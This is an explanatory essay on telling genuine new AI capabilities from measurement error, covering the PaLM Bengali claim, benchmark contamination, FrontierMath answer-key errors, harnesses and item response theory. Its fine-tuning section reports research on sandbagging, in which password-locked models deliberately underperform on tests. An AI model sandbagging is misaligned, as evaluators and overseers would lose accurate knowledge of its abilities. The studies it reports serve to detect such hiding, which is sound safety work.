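# Testing AI systems for abilities their record does not predict, and telling new ability from measurement error

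## What else could explain a surprising capability?

AI systems sometimes do things nobody expected. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, may solve a kind of problem that defeated earlier models or work in a language its developers never set out to teach it. Researchers, companies and governments then have to decide whether the system has gained an ability, whether it had the ability all along, or whether the test misled them. If they are wrong, people will either rely on the system for something it can't do or be unprepared for the misuse of a real ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

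### The Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google AI program had adapted "on its own" to prompts in Bengali, the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know" (transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, a large language model whose technology Google later built into its chatbot Bard.

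Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that PaLM's training data did contain Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Google's own paper on the model put the share at 0.026%. Google replied that it had never denied this. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, said the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or answer questions, and that the model had learned to do both anyway. This claim is narrower than the broadcast's. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a bolder version of it at a developers' conference the year before, saying, "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are the same sentence in two languages, and ordinary translation software is trained on them.

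PaLM's training text ran to 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so even 0.026% of it is about 200 million tokens. A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported how much Bengali the text contained. The researchers ran a language detector over the text, split the mixed-language passages into sentences, and used another program to match sentences with the same meaning. They found 826,933 passages written only in Bengali, 16,138 passages that contained a Bengali translation, and 43,046 matched sentence pairs. The matching program makes mistakes, and the researchers expect its accuracy to vary by language. But even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were false matches, more than 4,000 would remain, and Pichai's "never" would still be wrong.

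It is harder to say how much PaLM's ability to translate depended on the translation pairs in its training data. Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained translations. They tested these models on translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Removing the passages lowered the score by 7.4 points in a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but by only 2 or 3 points in a model with 8 billion. PaLM had 540 billion, which suggests that it depended on the pairs less. However, nobody retrained PaLM itself without them, and the small models translated languages such as Bengali too badly for the comparison to be much use there. So PaLM did not learn Bengali from nothing, but it is still unclear how far it learned to translate Bengali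 without examples.

### One model, four scores

The same researchers asked the full PaLM to translate 1,012 English sentences into Bengali and changed only the form of the request. When the prompt named the two languages in English, PaLM scored 27.8 on a measure of character overlap with a human translation, and about a third of its output was not in Bengali. When the prompt named each language in its own script, the score rose to 43.5. With English names and five sample translations, it reached 47.2. With two-letter language codes, it was below 1.

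PaLM's performance (what it did on one test under one set of conditions) changed each time, while its capability (what it can do under some reasonable set of conditions) stayed the same. This distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who called the underlying capacity "competence". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they do expect objects to fall, and their clumsy hands hide it. A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

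Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the two possible errors with a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of nerves. They complain that people who study language models look for the first error and overlook the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding that a model has a capacity from one success or lacks it from one failure.

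Much depends on how "reasonable" is defined. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of prompts stays above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. By that standard, PaLM's ability to translate Bengali without sample translations looks doubtful. By a looser standard, one good prompt is enough. The stricter standard suits a business that wants to rely on the system, while the looser one suits somebody worried about misuse, because a determined user will look for the prompt that works.

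### How developers train and test a model

Developers build a language model in stages, which Türkoğlu (2026) describes for engineers in *Large Language Models*. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. Post-training changes the model further, using example answers, human rankings of its answers, or automatic rewards for correct ones. The training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model cannot have learned from text published after it unless the developers trained the model again.

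Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to find out what the finished model can do. They may run the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory, a budget or repeated attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show an ability it has, and its simplest form is rewording a prompt, as in the Bengali experiment. Researchers often report the resulting score as if it were the ability itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that users care about whether the system can do mathematics, not about its score on any particular mathematics benchmark. *Position* (2025) adds that researchers rarely spell out the ability a benchmark stands for, so it is unclear what a higher score means.

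### Where expectations come from

A result is surprising only if it differs from what people expected, and expectations about AI have four main sources, of which earlier scores are the most familiar. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. That entry was out of date by the end of the year, because AI systems had settled several long-open problems in mathematics.

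A capability that looks surprising from a single score may be predictable from the trend across models. The same report cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Even if every earlier model failed a task, the first success on it is very surprising only if the task is far more complex than that trend predicts.

A capability can also seem surprising because people are wrong about what the training data contains. In the Bengali case, Pichai found the translation remarkable partly because he mistakenly believed the data held no parallel sentences.

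The last source is theory. Margaret Mitchell's objection rested on the theory that no AI can speak a language it has never had access to, which in this case supported the right conclusion. Some theories are much firmer than that. Millière and Rathkopf cite proofs that transformers, the network design behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems when they must answer at once, though writing out intermediate steps lets them solve more. Other theories are informal, such as the argument in *Large Language Models and Emergence* by Krakauer, Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025), who see little reason to expect intelligence from systems that developers have trained by "endless benchmark targeting". When a result contradicts a proof, it is sensible to suspect the test or question whether the proof's conditions applied, but when it contradicts an informal argument, the argument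 itself may also be wrong.

### The rival explanations

Seven explanations compete for any result that beats expectations. Each should leave its own traces.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The answer was in the training data | Accuracy drops on reworded questions and on questions written after the training cutoff |
| The answer leaked during the test | The success disappears once testers block web access and clear out leftover files |
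| A shortcut or a scoring error | Accuracy drops when testers remove the cue, or a check by hand finds wrong answers that the scorer passed |
| Chance or selective reporting | Fresh attempts fall back towards the old level, and a full count of attempts includes many failures |
| Human help | The success fades when people stop giving hints or picking out the best answers |
| An old ability that earlier tests missed | An older model succeeds too, given the same prompt, tools and budget |
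| A new ability | The success holds on fresh versions of the task, and older models fail even with the same help |

In practice, memorization and sensitivity to wording are hard to tell apart, because both can lower a model's score on reworded questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and found that the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points. In law and in ethics, the drop was 19.8 points. The paper takes this as evidence that part of the score reflects familiarity with the questions' wording. That is plausible, but Kearns points to studies in which paraphrases or changed names shift results even without contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in the training data).

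Shuffling the answer options also can't distinguish a model that relies on the position of an answer from one that has memorised the letter of the right answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a finding by Gupta and colleagues that a new order can lower MMLU accuracy by up to 13%, and treats it as a sign that models exploit superficial patterns. Either kind of model could lose accuracy when the order changes.

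*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a better-targeted check by Deng and colleagues, who hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could. Knowing the subject does not reveal which wrong answers an examiner chose, so the result is hard to explain unless the models had been exposed to the test. The sceptical paper concludes that contamination "can rarely be ruled out". This is fair for models whose training data outsiders cannot search, but failing to rule out contamination does not show that it explains the whole score. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an unusually open model, but warns that readers could mistake its findings for a "debunking" of what language models can do.

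Ruling out chance requires a different kind of evidence, because changing the questions will not expose it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a model capable of a task if its probability of answering correctly on each attempt exceeds a set threshold, and treats a rare success below that threshold as a lucky guess. One published success does not show whether the model's probability is above the threshold. Selective reporting makes this problem worse. Kearns cites work by Singh and colleagues showing that such reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of models.

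There is no sharp line between eliciting an ability a model already has and helping it do the task, so testers have to decide where to draw one. The five sample translations in PaLM's prompt came from outside the model, but five sentences cannot teach anybody Bengali, so it makes sense to treat them as eliciting what PaLM already had. A hint that contains the key step of a proof, by contrast, supplies part of what the test was supposed to measure.

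Several of these explanations can hold at once. PaLM's training data contained translations, and the usual prompt also hid much of what the model could do. The experiments with smaller models also suggest that larger ones need less translated text, which looks like a real gain in ability. A tester therefore has to ask how much of the result each explanation accounts for.

### Three meanings of "new"

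The last row of the table is ambiguous, and so is the word "emergent", which both CBS and Google used. Krakauer and colleagues found that writers on language models use it for both sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow and abilities that nobody explicitly trained. On *60 Minutes* it meant skills that the systems "weren't expected to have". It helps to say what an ability is new *to*.

A surprising capability may be new to the documented record, meaning the published scores, failures and trends that people use to infer what AI can do. This is the easiest kind of novelty to establish and the weakest, because a better prompt can produce it in a model that has not changed.

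An ability is new to a model if it was absent before a particular training step and present after it. The step has to be named because every ability of a trained network is new compared with the random numbers it started from. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent abilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Scores from before and after a training step do not show whether an ability was latent or absent. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with automatic rewards. The earlier version may already have been able to solve many of the same problems some of the time.

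Finally, an ability may be new to the world, with no precedent in human writing. PaLM's ability to translate Bengali was not, since people translate between Bengali and English every day. Claims that an ability is new in this sense are the hardest to support, partly because nobody can search everything people have written, and partly because a system can produce a new answer with a familiar ability. For example, a computer can use a centuries-old method to multiply two 100-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

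## How far can a record of failure be trusted?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring the ability out. If it passes and nothing gave the answer away, it can do the task. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A model that solves 30% of a set of problems may solve many more under better conditions.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings out good answers across a representative set of inputs. A reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that a model lacks a capability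 in this sense, and nobody can try them all.

Failure can still be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, if a model with the ability would very likely have passed. If a test procedure is known to bring out an ability nine times in ten when a model has it, a failure is ten times as likely from a model that lacks the ability as from one that has it. If the procedure works only half the time, the ratio is two to one, and the failure is only weak evidence. Testers can raise the ratio by trying harder to elicit the ability, starting with the methods that need the fewest resources.

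### Prompts and the length of answers

Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, and it was enough to turn failure into success in PaLM's Bengali translations. Even irrelevant details can affect performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. If a model succeeds after a rewording or a few worked examples, it probably had the ability already, provided the new prompt does not contain the method. However, ordinary users with ordinary prompts may not get the same performance.

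Letting a model write out its reasoning usually helps too, but longer answers are not always better. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, the small models did better on average than the large ones. Hakim then asked seven models to answer those problems again in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points, while the small models' fell by 3.1. On the school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the small models had led by 13.1 points, but with short answers the large ones led by 7.7. The ranking also reversed on the science and mathematics questions from MMLU. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, with no reasoning, accuracy fell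 in both groups.

Hakim says the reversals "prove" that large models have superior hidden abilities, which is too strong. The 115 problems were chosen because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have helped those models somewhat. The two reversals come from only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. One of the four "large" models had 32 billion parameters, less than half the study's threshold for that label. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rank models by their scores on a single prompt, since the same wording can help one model and hinder another.

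### Apple's puzzles

A model also needs enough room to give its answer, and this requirement became the subject of a public dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could gradually make harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size.

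Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, and the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote it correctly. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's team had counted the models' failures on some unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures of reasoning. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across.

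The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, but the first explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. The models were already failing with ten discs, a puzzle whose 1,023 moves fit into roughly 10,000 tokens. The Apple researchers reported that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help much. Writing a program that solves the puzzle does not show that a model can carry out the moves, because such programs appear in many textbooks.

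*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the Apple team's tests. Given only River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still ran into trouble at around eight discs, even when allowed to work in stages. So Apple's team had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but a narrower one than "collapse" suggested. Small errors can also add up to total failure when one wrong move ruins the answer. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish a 1,023-move solution only about 36% of the time.

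### Tools, budgets and repeated attempts

The next methods need extra software or computing time. A well-documented example involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Tiers 1–3 contain the easier problems, and Tier 4 contains the research-level ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported how many problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved by at least one model (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025).

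ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI thinks the search tool explains this, since some of the problems depend on obscure results that a solver has to find and adapt. Success with a tool shows what the model and the tool can do together, but not whether the model could have succeeded alone. This limitation matters much more for judging how well the model reasons than for judging what a user could achieve with it.

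Repeated attempts can reveal solutions that a model finds only occasionally. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain shrank with each doubling of the number of runs, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the last. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the gains, because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. But a single success in 32 attempts does not show that the model is reliable.

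Epoch then took ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. That makes a 5% chance of success per attempt very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a much smaller chance. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. In the 132 attempts GPT-5 had at each problem in total, it would have only about a 12% chance of solving a problem like this.

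### The FrontierMath correction

More attempts don't help if the answer key is wrong. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) in at least one of the runs Epoch had collected. Epoch estimated that the total would stay below 70% however many times the models were run. It allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems and thought another 20% or so were probably beyond the models of the time.

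The allowance was far too small. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these errors were probably real. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, after a human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical" and reported that the ranking of models had hardly changed, although scores had risen across the board.

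The correction casts doubt on the ceiling that Epoch had estimated. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors, leaving 172 without. Models had solved 165 problems by October. The solved problems and the sound ones may not match exactly, but the totals are so close that errors in the test may explain much of the models' apparent limit. If so, many of GPT-5's extra attempts went to problems on which a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

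The errors' effect on any one model's score is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the uncorrected Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of about 75% on the corrected version. About 38% of the Tier 4 problems had errors. If GPT-5.5 had failed all of those, and then solved the corrected versions at the same rate as the other problems, its score would have risen to about 57%. The remaining gap suggests either that the corrected problems were unusually easy for it or that the conditions of the second test helped. OpenAI published the first score, while the second came from Epoch's own software at maximum reasoning effort.

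A low score can also come from errors in a benchmark or in how testers run it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records several examples. When xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of its 48 attempts had run into connection errors, which Epoch generally counted as wrong answers. Epoch later raised the token limit tenfold because models kept exceeding it. One public problem contained a mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

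A test can record a failure when the model being tested did not answer. The newsletter *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. These failures provide no evidence about what Fable 5 can do.

The corrected FrontierMath did not stay difficult for long. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares models, now lists a best score of 100% on Tier 4, which also shows that the answer key no longer prevents a perfect score.

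### A harness and a perfect score

In 2026, a harness, the software around a model, appeared to turn a poor result into a perfect one. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, which is made of small, unfamiliar games. A system gets no rules and no stated goal, so it has to discover both by acting. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2%, then the highest score of any model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had time to test the model at only one of its reasoning settings.

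NVIDIA then reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% inside its agent system, AVO, completing all 183 levels of the benchmark's 25 public games. AVO stores what the model has learned, so the model does not have to start again when it runs out of room for text. A supervisor program suggests a new approach when the model seems stuck.

NVIDIA opens its post by saying that AVO "elevates" Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but later warns readers not to treat the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The reasoning setting, agent system and test conditions had all changed, and NVIDIA did not run the model with and without AVO under the same conditions.

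The harness may have been fitted to the test. NVIDIA originally built AVO for software engineering, including improving low-level code for its graphics chips, and did not tell the model the rules of the games, which counts against the suspicion. But its engineers based parts of the interface on VISTA, an earlier system that had already completed the same 183 levels, so they knew that the general design worked on these games. Testing AVO on the benchmark's private games would be the obvious way to check that it can handle games its designers have not seen, but NVIDIA reports no such results.

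The result does not seem to depend on anything specific to AVO. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score with the same model and a different harness, whose code is public. Both companies were promoting their own software, but two successes make it hard to regard 30% as the limit of what Opus 5 can do with help.

ARC Prize leaves harnesses out of its official scores. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should not need outside help with new tasks. This rule is sensible for comparing models but poor for estimating what people can do with a model, because they are free to add a harness. To find out how much the harness contributes, testers could put a much weaker model inside it. If that model also scored close to 100%, the harness would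 account for most of the score.

### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, differs from the other methods because it changes the model itself. It can bring out an ability that no known prompt reveals, but it can also teach the model something new. To test how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues made models with hidden abilities that they knew about.

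The researchers trained each model on examples that showed a strong answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it did not. The trained model performed well when given the password and otherwise imitated the weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

| Training used to recover the ability | Result |
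|---|---|
| A single good example, on tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers to MMLU questions | Recovered most of it |
| Good examples of how to explain mistakes in computer code | Improved the model, but left a large gap |
| Examples from a weaker model | Raised accuracy above the weaker model's own, but not to the full level |
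| Rewards for good answers, after training on poor examples | Recovered most of it if the examples were not too poor |

Training on one type of problem often unlocked others, including some the researchers had locked with a different password. This helps testers, who may have good examples of only some of the abilities they are looking for. The method is less reliable when no good examples exist, which might happen if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of any human expert.

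A single example cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability that the example brought out. This argument becomes weaker as the number of examples needed grows. Testers can check by giving the same training to a model that they have good reason to think lacks the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the task. Testers should also use problems that differ from the examples, since a model may learn only to copy a particular solution.

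Later experiments used hidden abilities that were harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared ordinary password locks with a new kind that disrupts the model's internal processing. Better prompts overcame both kinds of lock on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning overcame the new kind on programming tasks. Steering, which changes the signals inside a model as it runs, failed on the multiple-choice questions.

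*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, can be detected. One team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Prompting did not consistently restore the missing performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct example did. However, the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

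Testers can use the method from these experiments to estimate how far to trust their own failures to find an ability. They can hide a known ability in a copy of a model, ask colleagues who do not know the password to look for it, and count how often the colleagues find it. This success rate would probably be too high, because researchers installed the locks in these experiments by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may remove such locks unusually easily. Greenblatt and colleagues got broadly similar results with models they had locked from the start of training, but they tried this only on a toy task.

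If colleagues usually find the planted ability but the same methods find nothing in the original model, the failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if experts have solved the test problems and the records show that the model made a real attempt, without refusing or running out of tokens. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the tools and budgets the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not reveal how much a model would gain from tools or a harness, so testers have to try those separately.

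### Searching for unlisted abilities

To use any of these methods, testers must already know which ability they are looking for. If nobody has tested a model for an ability, there is no record of failure, but people may mistake the lack of recorded successes for one. Developers can look for such abilities by letting experts or users explore a model freely, but this is slow and depends on what those people think to try.

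Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) automated the search in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One model invents a task, writes the instructions and decides how to score the answers. A second model, which may be another copy of the first, attempts the task. The program keeps a list of the tasks tried and prompts the first model for a new task that is interestingly different. The researchers ran the search on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. People who checked samples of the results mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

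A search like this covers a wider range of tasks than a team writing tests by hand, but it can't find abilities that the first model's tasks don't test. If the same model writes the task and judges the answer, its mistakes may also go unnoticed. Testers can check a surprising success with a proper test of that specific ability. They should be slower to trust a failure, since the task may be faulty, as many of FrontierMath's problems were.

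## What level of performance should be expected, and are sudden jumps real?

To judge how surprising a success is, testers need to estimate how likely it was beforehand. They can base the estimate on the model's size, its scores on related tests, its answers to easier questions, or the trend across earlier models. Each method replaces a vague sense of what the model should be able to do with a number, but if the method's assumptions are wrong, an ordinary success can look surprising.

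### Size and related scores

When developers increase a language model's parameters, training data and computing budget together, its error in predicting text falls according to a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by roughly the same fraction. Kearns attributes much of the AI investment boom to faith in these "neural scaling laws".

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token in text like its training data. Forecasting whether it can add numbers or spot a legal mistake also requires knowing how performance on those tasks depends on next-token prediction, and that relationship may be much less regular.

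Ruan and colleagues, whose 2024 method Kearns examines, predicted performance from scores on other benchmarks instead of from model size. They condensed each model's scores into a few numbers, then fitted a curve relating those numbers to performance on a new task. Psychologists similarly use latent factor models to explain a person's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities.

Kearns finds a flaw in both approaches. Factor models ignore the strong effect of a language model's size on its scores, so the "abilities" they extract mostly rank language models by number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues' method ignores measurement error, so it can mistake quirks of particular benchmarks for ability. Kearns built a combined model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unfamiliar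 benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

A surprisingly high score means different things depending on what the forecast was based on. A model may beat a forecast based on its size because its developers used better data. If it also beats a forecast based on its scores on other tests, its general strength does not explain the result, and testers have more reason to look for a specific cause.

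### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters extend the trend in these horizons to predict what later models will do.

Forecasts of AI time horizons depend on which years of data they use. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 42 hours at the fastest. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fitting the trend only to data from 2024 and 2025 made the predicted date for AI to complete month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

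The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. METR's calculation treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a stated horizon of four hours could then have a true horizon of about nine hours, so its success on a nine-hour task would not be surprising.

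Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard for an AI system to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but rose steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

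The biggest discrepancy appears when people apply the trend to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The title is stronger than this comparison supports, because benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while company research is messier, and a trend can be accurate for one and badly wrong for the other. But a forecast made from benchmarks is little help in judging when success on messy work should be surprising.

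### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for examinations, gives an expectation for each question. It places test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Statisticians estimate abilities and difficulties together from a record of which models answered which questions correctly. A question counts as difficult if only strong models tend to solve it.

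Suppose a model's ability, estimated from its answers to easier questions, is four units below the difficulty of ten hard ones. It would then have about a 1.8% chance of solving each hard question. If its answers are independent, its chance of solving three or more is about 6 in 10,000.

Such a result calls for an explanation, but the calculation does not say which one is right. Contamination, a flaw in the test or a narrow ability that the easier questions didn't measure could each produce it. The three questions may also depend on the same trick, in which case treating them as independent exaggerates the surprise. And the estimated gap may simply be too large, which matters a great deal:

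| Difficulty minus ability | Chance on each question | Chance of solving at least three of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 27% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |

An error of two units in a question's estimated difficulty turns a result that should almost never happen into one that happens about one time in nine. A change of language can shift difficulty by that much. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of MMLU questions in English and six other languages. In Spanish, 21% of the questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions, and the average shift was about 1.1 units. In Swahili, 69% differed, and the average shift was about 2.7 units. Anyone who used the English difficulties to predict a model's answers in Swahili would find many surprising results caused by the change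 of language.

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), Luo, Wu and colleagues tested how well the method predicts individual answers. They gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice questions in 11 medical topics and removed the questions that did not fit the rest of their topic. Their version of the formula also included each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated the questions' properties from 57 models' answers. For each of the other models, they estimated its ability from 80% of the questions and predicted its answers to the rest.

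The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, or 81.2% when the poorly fitting questions were kept. The researchers did not compare these results with a simple rule, such as predicting that each model will do what most models did on the question, so it is hard to say how much the ability estimates contributed. Because about one prediction in six was wrong, a single unexpected answer means very little.

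### Improbable answer patterns

Examiners have long seen candidates fail easy questions and pass hard ones. Such a candidate may have copied, seen some of the questions in advance or misunderstood the instructions. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, use person-fit statistics to find these cases.

One such statistic, infit, adds up the squared differences between a candidate's actual and expected scores on each question, then divides by the total expected from chance alone. A value near 1 is normal, a much higher one means the answers are erratic, and a much lower one means they are suspiciously regular. Another statistic, Zₕ, takes the log-probability of the whole answer pattern, subtracts the value expected at the candidate's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the pattern is improbable.

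In the example above, exactly three successes on the ten hard questions would give an infit of about 16 and a Zₕ of about −6.7. If the same test included hundreds of easier questions that the model answered as expected, both values would be closer to normal. Testers who suspect something odd about the hard questions should therefore check those separately.

Luo and colleagues used Zₕ as supporting evidence in a simpler check of whether each model's accuracy fell as the questions got harder. It usually did. One small Mistral model's accuracy fell from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest. Four of the 15 weakest models were exceptions, including a version of CodeLlama that scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. Another exception was codex-mini, one of the strongest models, which scored 88.5% on the easiest questions and 98.1% on the next group.

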